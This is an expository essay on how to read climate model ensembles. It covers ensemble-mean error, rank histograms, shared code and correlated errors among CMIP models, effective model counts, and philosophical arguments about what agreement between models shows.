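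So the average beats a typical single model in both readings. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) made an argument common among climate scientists: it expected the average to outperform individual models to the extent that their errors are independent, and it reported that results show this to be the case. But the average should also do better under the indistinguishable reading, with an error of 1.02 against 1.41 for a typical single model. Its smaller error alone therefore can't show that the models' errors cancel well enough for the average to approach the truth. Testing that requires looking at how the average's error changes as models are added.

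One formula covers both readings. Let $s$ be the typical error of a single model, measured against reality, and $\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of two models. The error of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the models scatter around the truth independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the error shrinks towards zero as more models are added. In the indistinguishable reading, $\rho$ is 0.5 even if the modellers worked independently, because every error is a model's value minus the same real value. If reality happens to be unusually warm, all the models look too cold.

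### What CMIP3 showed

Knutti and colleagues compared the CMIP3 models with observed surface temperatures from 1980 to 1999, place by place, for winter and summer. They then averaged random groups of two models, three models and so on up to 22, and measured the typical local error of each average.

Most of the reduction in error came from averaging the first five models, and adding more after ten brought almost no improvement. The remaining error was more than half that of a single model. An estimated half of the typical error would remain even in an average of infinitely many models of the same quality.

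If the models' errors had been independent, the average of 22 models would have had about 21% of a single model's error. Under the indistinguishable reading, it would have had about 72%. The observed figure is between the two but closer to 72%, so CMIP3 clearly fails the truth-plus-error test and fits the indistinguishable reading better, though not perfectly.

The in-between result has more than one possible explanation. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out that what to expect of independent models depends on the quantity being compared. A perfect model should be able to reproduce a long-term average, because most natural fluctuations cancel out over enough years. For such quantities, one could reasonably want independent models to have unrelated errors, so an error that remains after averaging across the models suggests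 that they share mistakes. Knutti and colleagues also found signs of shared mistakes. The remaining errors were often in places with known problems, such as mountains that are too smooth at the models' resolution and coasts where cold water wells up in currents too narrow for the grid. Models also share code and ideas, which would make their errors alike.

The case against truth plus error is much simpler for a year-by-year temperature record. Even a perfect model would have an El Niño in the same year as the real Pacific only by luck. Abramowitz and colleagues illustrate this with 30 imaginary models made of random numbers. When they scatter the models around the observations, the average follows every bump in the observed record. When they scatter both the models and the observations around a common trend, the average is far smoother than the observations, as it is in real charts of twentieth-century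 warming.

The ensemble average is not a climate that could occur, because averaging removes most natural fluctuations and can also cancel some of the forced changes. This cancellation is worst for rainfall. If half the models shift a rain belt north and half shift it south, the average shows little change in either place, even though every model projects a large one.

### Rank histograms

The two readings also lead to different predictions about where observations should fall among the models, and weather forecasters already had a tool for checking this, the rank histogram. To make one, a researcher lines up the 30 simulated temperatures for one place from coldest to warmest and notes which of the 31 possible positions the observed temperature would take. The researcher repeats this for every place on the map and draws a bar chart of how often each position came up.

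If reality is indistinguishable from the models, an observation is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, and the chart is flat. An ensemble that is too narrow gives a U shape, because observations too often fall above or below its whole range. One that is too wide gives a hump in the middle, and one that is generally too warm or too cold gives a slope.

Truth plus error would produce a pronounced hump in the histogram. If each of 30 models is as likely to be too warm as too cold, the number that are too cold has the same distribution as the number of heads in 30 coin tosses. That number would be between 10 and 20 about 96% of the time. With a flat histogram, it would be in that range only 35% of the time.

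The climate scientist James Annan explains why he considers this the natural test in a 2010 blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*. Forecasters call an ensemble reliable if events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and they normally check this by seeing whether its rank histogram is flat. Annan and his colleague Julia Hargreaves applied the test to CMIP3 and could not reject the idea that reality was one more member, at least for the broad patterns of present-day climate. CMIP5 gave much the same result, though its spread was, if anything, slightly too wide. Ensembles built from a single model tended to be too narrow.

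This is the best evidence against treating the spread as only a lower bound, but it has some weaknesses. Neighbouring places have similar temperatures, so a map with thousands of points contains far fewer independent tests. Abramowitz and colleagues add that errors can look like a wrong spread. An ensemble that is too warm in the tropics and too cold at the poles produces a U shape, but widening the spread would not be the right fix.

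The most serious weakness is tuning. Modellers adjust their models to fit today's climate, which partly explains the good histogram for it, but they cannot adjust them to fit the temperatures of 2090. Knutti and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well a CMIP3 model reproduced present temperatures and how much warming it projected, so models can agree closely about today and still differ widely about the future. Past warming is a closer stand-in for future warming than today's climate is, and the models have done less well on it. A test of the CMIP3 models on local temperature trends from 1950 to 2010 did not produce a flat histogram.

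### Reading "2 to 4 degrees"

Readers need to know which emissions scenario is meant when they are told that models project 2 to 4 degrees of warming this century. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan defend roughly this range as credible, but say it depends on how fast carbon dioxide emissions grow. If the range spans several scenarios, part of its width comes from choices that people have yet to make. Hargreaves and Annan are confident only in broad statements, such as that land will warm about 50% more than the oceans. They found little evidence that models can be trusted on fine local detail.

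The uncertainty range drawn from an ensemble depends on how the models are assumed to relate to reality. Suppose 30 models average 3°C of warming under one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A scientist who treats reality as one more member of the ensemble would go two standard deviations either way and publish 2 to 4°C. One who assumes that each model gives the truth plus error would calculate the uncertainty of the average, which is 0.5 divided by the square root of 30, and publish 2.8 to 3.2°C from the same simulations. Given how CMIP3 behaved, the second range is far too narrow. Knutti and colleagues list a family of published statistical methods whose ranges narrow in this way as models are added.

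The share of models above some level also does not give the probability of exceeding it. Tebaldi and Knutti compared two ways of estimating summer warming in western North America from the same CMIP3 models. In a simple count, 38% of the models exceeded 4°C. With a method that gave less weight to outliers and to models with large errors, the probability of exceeding 4°C was 100%. A count of models is a reasonable place to start, but the result depends too much on the method to be treated as a measured probability.

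Warming could still fall outside the range. If 2°C and 4°C are the lowest and highest results of 30 models, and reality is indistinguishable from them, actual warming will fall outside that range in 2 cases out of 31, or about 6% of the time. An error common to all the models would raise that figure by an amount that can't be calculated from the spread alone. A single hot or cold year outside the range proves very little, particularly if the published figures are averages over decades.

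The range supports modest but useful conclusions. Many groups made their best attempt at simulating the climate under the stated emissions, and none got less than 2 degrees of warming. Someone planning a sea wall or a reservoir should treat 4 degrees as a serious possibility, but not as the worst case. If the next round of CMIP gives 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, it is worth checking which models dropped out before concluding that scientists have become more certain.

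## How independent the models are of one another

If ten centres each wrote a good climate model from scratch, the ten models would resemble one another. They would all conserve energy, solve the same equations of motion, and use the same measured values for how much infrared radiation carbon dioxide absorbs. Similarity between models is therefore not a fault in itself, which makes it hard to define an independent model.

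In probability theory, two events are independent if learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Good climate models can't be independent in this sense. If one model gives the Sahara an average July temperature of 35°C, another will probably give a similar figure, since both modeling groups were trying to reproduce the same real climate.

Model dependence is the degree to which models share code, ideas or data and so tend to share errors. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should be independent only where observations do not settle how to represent a process. For example, if two groups use different formulas for clouds and measurements cannot rule out either, their models give two separate estimates of how clouds respond to warming. If both groups use the same formula, the second estimate partly repeats the first.

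Every model contains many such choices, so two models can be dependent for one question and independent for another. The difference between two formulas is also hard to judge. A formula may strongly affect one model but hardly affect another, or may look accurate only because it cancels an error elsewhere. Researchers have tried to address these problems by tracing the ancestry of models and comparing their output and errors.

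### Tracing where the code came from

Under the simplest definition, models are independent if different groups developed them separately. But groups often copy an existing model, give it a new name and change some of its parts. Someone who downloads the results sees two names and may assume the models are separate.

Boé (2018), in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections*, counted how many whole components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) CMIP5 models shared and compared this with how similar their results were. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, sharing even one component made the results measurably more similar, both globally and regionally, and no component appeared to matter more than the others.

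Boé used version numbers to decide which components were the same. He treated two components as different only if the main number differed, so the land models CLM4 and CLM4.5 counted as one. But centres do not number their versions consistently, and one centre's step from 4 to 4.5 may involve more rewriting than another's step from 4 to 5, so he probably misclassified some pairs. Random mistakes would tend to weaken a relationship more than create one, so the finding is still fairly convincing.

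Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, built a family tree of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. Few modelling centres publish their source code, so the tree is based on journal articles, CMIP records and the centres' websites. The paper defines a family as all the models that descend from the same oldest ancestor.

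Borrowed components complicate such a tree, because a model can take its atmosphere from one centre and its ocean from another. Kuma and colleagues followed the atmosphere, and especially its parameterisations, because clouds cause most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity. This is sensible for studying sensitivity, but if Boé is right that the other components matter as much, the tree misses some of the dependence. Groups can also write their own code for a formula from another group's article, so that their models share an idea, and possibly its errors, but no code.

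The table gives the number of runs in each family, as listed in Kuma and colleagues' supplement. Each configuration or resolution of a model counts as one run, and repeats that differ only in their starting weather do not count.

| Family and origin | CMIP3 | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCM (National Center for Atmospheric Research, US) | 3 | 17 | 32 |
| ECMWF (European weather forecasting centre) | 5 | 9 | 27 |
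| HadAM (Hadley Centre, UK) | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| UCLA GCM (University of California, Los Angeles) | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| All other families | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 24 | 65 | 103 |
| Share of the three largest families | 50% | 52% | 69% |

A 2024 brief from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a research centre at the University of Victoria in Canada, gives the last two shares as about 70% and 52%. Both figures match the table, though the third-largest family was UCLA GCM in CMIP5 and HadAM in CMIP6. They are shares of runs, but counting models makes little difference. Of the 53 CMIP6 models whose sensitivity Kuma and colleagues compared, 37 (70%) came from the same three families.

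The number of families is less certain. The 2022 manuscript lists 14, and the Canadian brief's summary of the published article gives the same number. Kuma (2023), in a presentation with the same title, and Stanley (2023), in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, both give 12 main families. The word "main" may explain the difference, since several of the 14 have fewer than four models. The boundaries are also partly a matter of judgement. The CCM and ECMWF families have a common ancestor and separated in the 1980s, and Kuma and colleagues treated them as separate families because each had become so large and varied. Together, they would account for 59 of the 103 runs in CMIP6.

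The big families grew mainly because other centres could get the code. The CCM code is public, and weather services across Europe can license the ECMWF code. The HadAM family includes Australian and South Korean models. The Canadian, Russian and French IPSL models are still used mostly by the centres that wrote them. So the CCM family's large share of CMIP6 doesn't mean that climate scientists thought its approach to clouds was the most likely to be right. But a group may also choose a model because it is good, so some of the copying may reflect scientific judgement.

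### Do related models give similar answers?

Kuma and colleagues found that in some families, all the models fall on the same side of the average climate sensitivity. In their CMIP6 comparison, all six HadAM models and all three IPSL models are above the average, while all five UCLA GCM models are below it. Anyone who treats the six HadAM models as six separate findings of high sensitivity is probably counting some of the same evidence more than once.

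In the two largest families, however, sensitivity varies widely on both sides of the average. The Canadian brief attributes such differences to tuning. A centre that uses another centre's atmosphere model must adjust its parameters to suit a different ocean and land surface, which can considerably change how the whole model behaves.

The family resemblance is easier to see in the separate effects that add up to a model's sensitivity than in the total. As the planet warms, clouds reflect a different amount of sunlight and trap a different amount of heat. In the ECMWF family, the change in reflected sunlight consistently adds less to warming than average, and the change in trapped heat nearly always adds more. Most CCM models show the opposite pattern. Because the two effects partly cancel, it is hard to identify a model's family from its total sensitivity.

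The mix of model families can also change the ensemble average. Average sensitivity was 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. When Kuma and colleagues gave each founding ancestor equal weight, divided among its descendants, the difference fell to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent increase may therefore have come from sensitive families contributing more models, rather than from anything scientists had learned about the climate. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same reweighting widened some other differences between the two phases. For example, the difference in the extra heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide grew from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square metre.

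### Comparing what the models produce

Researchers can work around incomplete records by measuring how much the models' results differ instead of examining their code. Models with similar results then count as dependent.

*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) compared models using control simulations, which hold influences from outside the climate constant. It compared how surface temperature or rainfall varied from place to place and over time in each model, then used hierarchical clustering to turn the similarities into a tree. This method joins the two most similar models, then the next most similar models or groups, until all are connected.

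The tree reproduced many relationships that climate scientists already knew. Models from the same institution were close together, as were models with versions of the same atmosphere component and successive versions of one model. A perturbed-parameter ensemble of one model was separate from models with a different structure. Masson and Knutti concluded that assuming independence in such ensembles is not justified.

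*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) extended the work to the next phase, CMIP5. The CMIP5 models agreed better with observations than older ones, but most were closely related to their predecessors, and some also contained code and ideas from other models. Agreement between one phase of CMIP and the next is weak confirmation because many of the newer models are revised versions of earlier ones.

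These studies show that related models tend to have similar output, but models with similar output aren't necessarily related. Two models might produce the same excess of rain over the ocean, one because air rises too readily and the other because too little of the falling rain evaporates. They would look dependent although their formulas have nothing in common, and they might respond quite differently to warming.

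Kuma and colleagues describe a direct test of whether the models' family tree can be reconstructed from their output alone. Researchers built models of water flow from interchangeable modules, so they knew exactly which code each one contained, but they could not fully recover the tree from the output. Climate models are much more complicated, so the same problem probably affects them.

Two models can also produce similar output because both are accurate. Suppose they simulate average temperatures of 19.9 and 20.1°C for a region. If the observed average is 20°C, their similarity is desirable. If it is 17°C, both models are about 3°C too warm, possibly for the same reason. The models differ by 0.2°C in either case, so that difference alone can't be used to tell whether both are accurate or both are wrong.

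### Comparing their errors

The third definition deals with this by subtracting the observations from each model's output first. Two models are then dependent if their errors are correlated, so that where one is too warm, the other tends to be too warm as well. Physics that both models get right produces no error, so it no longer makes them look dependent. This definition comes closest of the three to what people want to know, because errors make an ensemble misleading.

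The result still depends on which variable the researcher picks. Two models with the same convection formula might make similar errors in tropical rainfall but unrelated errors in Arctic sea ice, so no single correlation describes how dependent they are.

The choice of observations also affects how independent the models appear. If a dataset is half a degree too cold over a region with few weather stations, every accurate model will seem too warm there, and the fault in the data will make their errors correlated. Abramowitz and colleagues report that when researchers selected the best subset of an ensemble, different observational datasets led to notably different subsets, even for surface air temperature, one of the best-measured quantities.

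Shared data can also hide a common error. If many centres tune their models to the same faulty dataset, the models' errors measured against that dataset will be small. Comparing those errors would then miss the dependence that the tuning created.

### The effective number of models

One measure of how much dependence matters for an average of 30 models is the effective number of models, which is how many fully independent models would give an equally accurate average.

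Suppose each of $n$ models departs from the true forced response by an amount that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the departures of any two models. This differs from the correlation used earlier for the error of an ensemble average, which was between errors measured against the real climate. The variance of a sum contains every model's own variance, which gives $n\sigma^2$, and a term for every ordered pair of models, which gives $n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

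$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

For independent models, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between models is 0.2, 30 models are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, to only 1.9. Adding more models hardly raises this effective number. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 models are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and no ensemble can have an effective number above $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, which in this case is 5.

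The ensemble spread does not reveal this loss, because an error common to all the models shifts them all by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.2, a scientist who treated the 30 models as independent would estimate from their spread that the average has a typical error of about $0.16\sigma$. The actual figure would be $0.48\sigma$, three times as large.

The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, but CMIP's models come in families of very different sizes. For a rough idea of how much this matters, suppose that all runs in a family are exact copies and that the families are independent of one another. The effective number is then

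$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_f p_f^2}$$

where $p_f$ is the share of all runs that belong to family $f$. With the runs that Kuma and colleagues count for all 14 families, this gives 8.0 for CMIP3, 7.3 for CMIP5 and 5.1 for CMIP6. CMIP collected more than four times as many runs in its sixth phase as in its third, but under these assumptions the simple average would rest on fewer independent models.

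The number of independent models could be higher than the number of families, because the models in a family are not copies of one another. The CCM family, for example, has a wide range of climate sensitivities. But families also share ideas, data and limits on computing power, which would lower the number.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated the effective number of models from their performance instead of their ancestry. They evaluated how well 24 models reproduced broad aspects of the twentieth-century climate, and used two methods to calculate how much unique information the ensemble contained. According to Kuma and colleagues, the 24 models were equivalent to about 8 independent ones. This probably matches the figure for CMIP3 families by coincidence, because the two calculations measure different things.

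Pennell and Reichler also found that each additional model contributed less new information, and that similarities extended across all the models, including those from different centres. Dropping duplicates from the same centre would therefore not be enough to make the models in an ensemble independent. The estimate of 8 effective models for CMIP3 could change with a different variable or set of observations.

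### Why independent models can have correlated errors

Researchers cannot measure $\rho$ directly because they don't know the true forced response. They have to compare the models with the observed climate instead, and the comparison itself introduces a correlation.

Under the indistinguishable reading, in which reality is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, that correlation is 0.5 even for independent models, as mentioned earlier. To derive the figure, let two models depart from the centre of the distribution by $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the observed climate by $b$. All three are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$. The measured errors are $a_1-b$ and $a_2-b$, and each has variance $2\sigma^2$. The only thing they have in common is $b$, so their covariance is $\sigma^2$, and the correlation is

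$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = 0.5$$

Abramowitz and colleagues note that Annan and Hargreaves, and separately Bishop and Abramowitz, proposed 0.5 as the value to expect from independent models. A researcher who expected zero and found 0.5 might conclude that the modellers had copied one another extensively, even if they had copied nothing.

The same algebra shows how natural fluctuations and real dependence combine. Suppose that the centre of the distribution is the true forced response, and that the observed climate departs from it only because of internal variability. Let $q$ be the variance of that departure divided by the variance of the models' own departures. The correlation $r$ that a researcher measures is then

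$$r = \frac{\rho+q}{1+q}$$

Very different ensembles can therefore produce the same measurement:

| Correlation between the models' departures ($\rho$) | Relative size of natural fluctuations ($q$) | Measured correlation ($r$) | Effective number out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

To interpret a measured correlation, a researcher needs to know how large the natural fluctuations are. They are large in a year-by-year record but small in an average over several decades, so a correlation of 0.5 in such an average would be good evidence of shared errors.

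The CMIP3 comparison with local temperatures from 1980 to 1999 falls between these cases but is closer to the second. Averaging infinitely many models would have left an estimated half of a typical model's error. That share is the square root of the measured correlation between models' errors, so the correlation was about 0.25. If natural fluctuations and faulty observations explain little of this correlation, the 22 models in the comparison were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

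A scientist who accepts 0.5 as the baseline even for long averages would disagree and see nothing suspicious in 0.25. On that view, reality differs from the centre of the models partly because of things that no modeller knows or can compute. For example, every modelling group has to smooth mountains to fit its grid, so all the models can make similar errors near the Andes even if no group has seen another's code.

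Models can share an error because the groups that built them copied the same formula or because they faced the same limit on computing power. The average is equally inaccurate either way, but the remedies differ. If the groups copied a formula for clouds, a centre that writes its own can add information. If they all smoothed the Andes because their grids were too coarse, another independently written model with the same grid would probably repeat the error. The correlation between the models is the same in both cases, so identifying the cause requires other evidence, such as records of who borrowed which code or a test with a finer grid.

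## What agreement between models is evidence for

In 2007 the climate scientist Richard Seager and colleagues reported that 18 of 19 models projected a drier American Southwest over the next hundred years. Eighteen models sound far more convincing than one. But models share code, ideas and limits on computing power, so it takes an argument to get from their agreement to the conclusion that the Southwest will dry. Philosophers of science call a result robust if it holds across different models, and the usual argument from robustness goes roughly like this:

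1. The models agree on a result.
2. They differ in the assumptions that might be wrong.
3. If one of those assumptions were producing the result, some of the models would disagree.
4. So the result is probably true.

The idea that agreement between models is evidence for a result comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 about models of animal and plant populations. Every such model simplifies so much that it is literally false, and it is hard to know whether a result reflects nature or the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they shared.

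Climate scientists often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence in a result. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, searched six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that did this. The search was rough, and the count doesn't show what share of papers relies on agreement. They found no discussion of how, or how much, models must differ for their agreement to count as confirmation, and only one limited attempt to measure independence. They point out that nobody is impressed when two very similar microscopes give the same view of the same slide. Much of the work on shared code and shared errors came after the paper.

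### What counts as agreement

Whether models agree depends on the question. If every model in an ensemble projects between 1.2 and 1.4°C of warming, they agree that warming will be between 1 and 1.5°C, but they may disagree about whether it will exceed 1.3°C.

For rainfall, scientists often ask only whether models agree on the direction of change. The IPCC's 2007 report shaded its rainfall maps where at least 66% of models agreed on the direction, and added dots where at least 90% did. Power (2012) used the same thresholds with 24 models. The 66% threshold is easy to meet by chance. If rainfall is not going to change, and each of 24 independent models shows a random increase or decrease, at least 16 of them will agree on the direction about 15% of the time. If the 24 models are equivalent to only 8 independent ones, the probability is nearer 30%. At least 22 of 24 independent models would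 agree by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so the dots are much stronger evidence of a real change than the shading.

Disagreement about the direction of change can also mislead. If greenhouse gases barely affect rainfall in a region, natural fluctuations will make rainfall increase in some models and decrease in others, even if all of them have the physics right.

### Parker's case against relying on agreement

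In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker set out the best-known objection. She looked for conditions under which agreement between models about the future would carry special weight, asked whether the climate models of the time met them, and called the findings disappointing.

If an ensemble probably contained at least one model good enough to settle the question, agreement among all the models would show that a prediction is probably true, because that model would agree too. Nobody would need to know which model it was. An ensemble that covered the whole range of plausible models would probably contain such a model. But Gluck (2023) explains in *Robustness of Climate Models* that CMIP's models are likely to be bunched together in one part of that range, and that nobody knows where the range ends.

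Agreement between models should raise scientists' confidence more when the models are more independent. One argument that it should raise confidence a lot adapts a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century. If each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors judge independently, a majority becomes increasingly likely to be right as the jury grows. Suppose 21 models each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, whichever answer is true. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds in favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so 21 of them multiply the odds by about 5,000. If the 21 models are worth only four independent ones, the odds rise about fivefold, and if they are copies of one another, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5.

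Parker also considered whether agreement might make a claim more secure without strengthening the evidence for it. If scientists discover that one model rests on a mistake, the others could still support the claim. Agreement doesn't give this security if the others contain the same mistake, and today's models leave out some of the same processes and share some risky simplifications.

Parker concluded that none of these arguments works for present-day models. She objects to treating agreement as a reason in itself to believe a claim, particularly a detailed claim about the future, but she also wrote that expectations of a warmer world are well founded.

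### How little independence is enough?

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that critics ask for too much independence. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that equilibrium climate sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and let $E$ be the set of model results $e$. The effect of all the results on the odds of $h$ is

$$\frac{\Pr(E\mid h)}{\Pr(E\mid \neg h)}=\frac{S(E,h)}{S(E,\neg h)}\times\prod_{e\in E}\frac{\Pr(e\mid h)}{\Pr(e\mid \neg h)}$$

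The product on the right is the effect the results would have if the models were independent. $S$ is the joint probability of the results divided by what it would be under independence, so the ratio of the two $S$ terms corrects for similarity between the models.

For example, let $h$ be the hypothesis that the true value is inside a certain range, and suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving a figure in that range if $h$ is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One such result doubles the odds of $h$, and two independent ones quadruple them. If the second model is an exact copy of the first, $S$ is 1.25 when $h$ is true and 2.5 when it is false. The correction is $1.25/2.5$, or one half, so the two results only double the odds.

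So the copy leaves the evidence unchanged. A model's result would count against the hypothesis it appears to support only if the model gave that result more often when the hypothesis was false than when it was true. Dethier thinks this is very unlikely for models that scientists have tested so thoroughly. He is right that agreement usually supports a hypothesis over its denial. But two exact copies also meet his condition, so meeting it does not mean that thirty models provide much more evidence than one. Parker's doubt was about a *significant* increase in confidence, which still depends on how similar the models' errors are.

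Dethier thinks the larger problem is that climate scientists now want to know which of several overlapping ranges is best, and rarely just whether a value lies inside or outside one range. If every model's estimate of climate sensitivity falls between 2.5 and 4°C, then every estimate also falls between 1.5 and 4.5°C and between 2 and 5°C. The models' agreement can't show which of those two wider ranges is better, and making the models more independent wouldn't help. Scientists would have to do something with the models other than check whether they agree.

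### Lloyd's defence: a shared cause with separate support

Levins wanted the models to differ in their simplifications but share one central assumption. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd based her defence of climate models on that shared part, which she calls the causal core in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2014). In climate models, the core is the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat. Models that share it may use different formulas for clouds and ocean mixing.

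Lloyd combines several kinds of evidence. Laboratory experiments have supported the core since the nineteenth century, when John Tyndall measured how gases absorb heat. Separate observations support each of the competing cloud and ocean formulas to some degree, but not enough to show which is best. The complete models also reproduce past warming. In the IPCC's 2007 report, 58 runs of 14 models with both human and natural influences gave an average twentieth-century warming close to the observed 0.8°C. Nineteen runs of five models with only natural influences also agreed with one another, but their late-century temperatures were too low, so agreement did not distinguish the good explanation from the bad one.

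Tuning is a worry for this argument because a model that is too sensitive can still match past warming if it overestimates the cooling from pollution. Suppose one model has the values used earlier in the simple formula for warming, a forcing of 1.7 watts per square metre and a loss of 2 watts per degree, which give 0.85°C. A second has a forcing of 1.3 and a loss of 1.53, which also give 0.85°C. If pollution later clears and the forcing reaches 5 in both, the first model warms by 2.5°C and the second by 3.3°C. Their agreement about past warming therefore doesn't show which of them has the right sensitivity.

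The data used to test a climate model can also make it look more accurate than it is. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues examined 280 papers based on CMIP5, 86 of which compared the models with observations. Most of these 86 relied on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by feeding observations into a weather model. Weather models use many of the same kinds of approximation as climate models, so a climate model and a reanalysis can agree because both are wrong in the same way. This is most likely for rainfall and evaporation, where observations are scarce and the reanalysis depends more on the weather model.

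Lloyd's argument holds up fairly well against the tuning objection because it rests on the pattern of observed warming across the globe and with height, not on the global average temperature alone. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Adjusting a cloud parameter to match the average temperature would not turn one pattern into the other.

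But her argument is about what caused past warming. It is much less useful for predicting how much warming is to come, and she herself uses measles to show the difference between explaining and predicting. Exposure to the virus explains every case, but by her account it is a poor predictor because only a small share of the people exposed fall ill.

For this reason, Gluck argues that Parker and Lloyd do not contradict each other. Several election models might all forecast a win for the same candidate. If they are all economic models that differ only in how heavily they weight the last quarter's growth, their agreement means little. The forecast is more convincing if one model uses the economy, another the candidates' popularity and a third their policies. But someone who wanted to reuse a model at the next election would care less about that variety and more about whether the model represents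 the causes correctly. Gluck concludes that confidence in climate projections should come from well-supported causes in the models, not from agreement among a diverse collection of them.

### Ruling out rival explanations

The philosopher Eric Winsberg instead argues, in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* (2018), that each new line of evidence adds support for a result when it rules out a plausible alternative explanation. Suppose a model puts climate sensitivity above 2°C. That might be because the true value is above 2°C, or because the model's grid is too coarse. If the result stays the same after modellers halve the size of the grid cells, the grid becomes a much less likely explanation. The formula for clouds might still be responsible, so they try a different formula.

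This turns a vague demand for variety into a practical instruction to change whatever might be producing the result. It also shows a gap in CMIP, since centres don't choose their cloud formulas to rule out rival explanations.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, thinks the approach fails even for clouds. A climate sensitivity above 2°C can explain the models' agreement only if both models are good enough to detect it, for reasons other than luck. But the two cloud formulas contradict each other. A scientist who thinks the difference matters must conclude that at most one of the models is good enough, so this explanation is impossible. A scientist who thinks it does not matter already expects the second model to give the same result, so running it rules nothing out.

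Most climate scientists would say they don't know whether the difference matters. Harris argues that they are only wavering between two positions, and that because the method fails under both, it fails for them too. This inference is doubtful, because someone who is unsure can assign some probability to the first cloud formula having produced the result. That explanation becomes less likely when a model without the formula gives the same answer.

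Harris's own analogy also supports part of the intuition. A detective questions a room of people, exactly one of whom saw a murder, and they all name the same suspect. If they haven't colluded, the detective should be more confident, because the real witness must have named that suspect too. Similarly, perhaps only one cloud formula in an ensemble is any good. If all the models give a sensitivity above 2°C, the model with that formula does too. But the detective knows there is a witness in the room, while climate scientists, as Parker points out, don't know that any of their models is good enough.

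### Can anyone trace an error to its source?

To rule out an assumption, scientists need to know what it does in the model. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that scientists often can't know this. Holism is the view that hypotheses can only be tested together, so when a prediction fails, scientists can tell that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which. Lenhard and Winsberg thought climate models were an especially bad case, because centres build them from separate modules that then interact too strongly for anyone to judge one on its own. If a model produces too little rain over India, the fault may lie in the formula for convection, the ocean module that supplies the sea temperatures, or an earlier adjustment that hid some other error.

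Their evidence was AMIP and other comparison projects, which had struggled to find out why some models did better than others. They expected models to keep disagreeing for the foreseeable future, and advised policymakers to accept this instead of waiting for the modellers to agree.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues accept part of this but think it describes how researchers use CMIP better than it describes the models. A team that works on one model for years can change a parameter and run it again, or start it from different conditions. It can also run a single column of the atmosphere and compare it with a much finer simulation. The team gradually learns what the model does and why, although no one member may know all of it. Someone who downloads thirty models' output can do none of this. Of the 280 CMIP5 papers, 98 tried to explain the models' results, but none of them examined the parameterisations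 in detail. A few other studies have done so, mostly for the radiation code, which rests on firmer physics than the formulas for clouds.

One modelling group's experience supports both sides. In Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think*, the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin describes how the group updated its model's clouds to improve the simulated response to carbon dioxide and found that the response became less accurate. Nobody had foreseen the problem, and the group needed several months of repeated testing to find the cause. People with the code and enough time can evidently trace an error, but doing so for every model in CMIP would take dozens of such efforts, so most users of the ensemble can see that the models agree without knowing why.

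### How old projections turned out

A projection published decades ago is a better test of a model than a match with past observations, because nobody could have tuned the model to observations that did not yet exist. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures observed afterwards. Ten of the projections were consistent with the observed warming.

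Some of the others went wrong because their authors misjudged future emissions, which is not a fault in the physics. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. A model that projected 20% too much warming because its authors assumed 20% too much forcing would pass this test. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. It showed too much warming, largely because they assumed higher methane and chlorofluorocarbon emissions than actually occurred, but its warming per unit of forcing was about right.

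The correction is fair, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Scientists know past forcing only roughly, mainly because the effect of pollution particles is uncertain, and more projections pass when the margin of error is wide.

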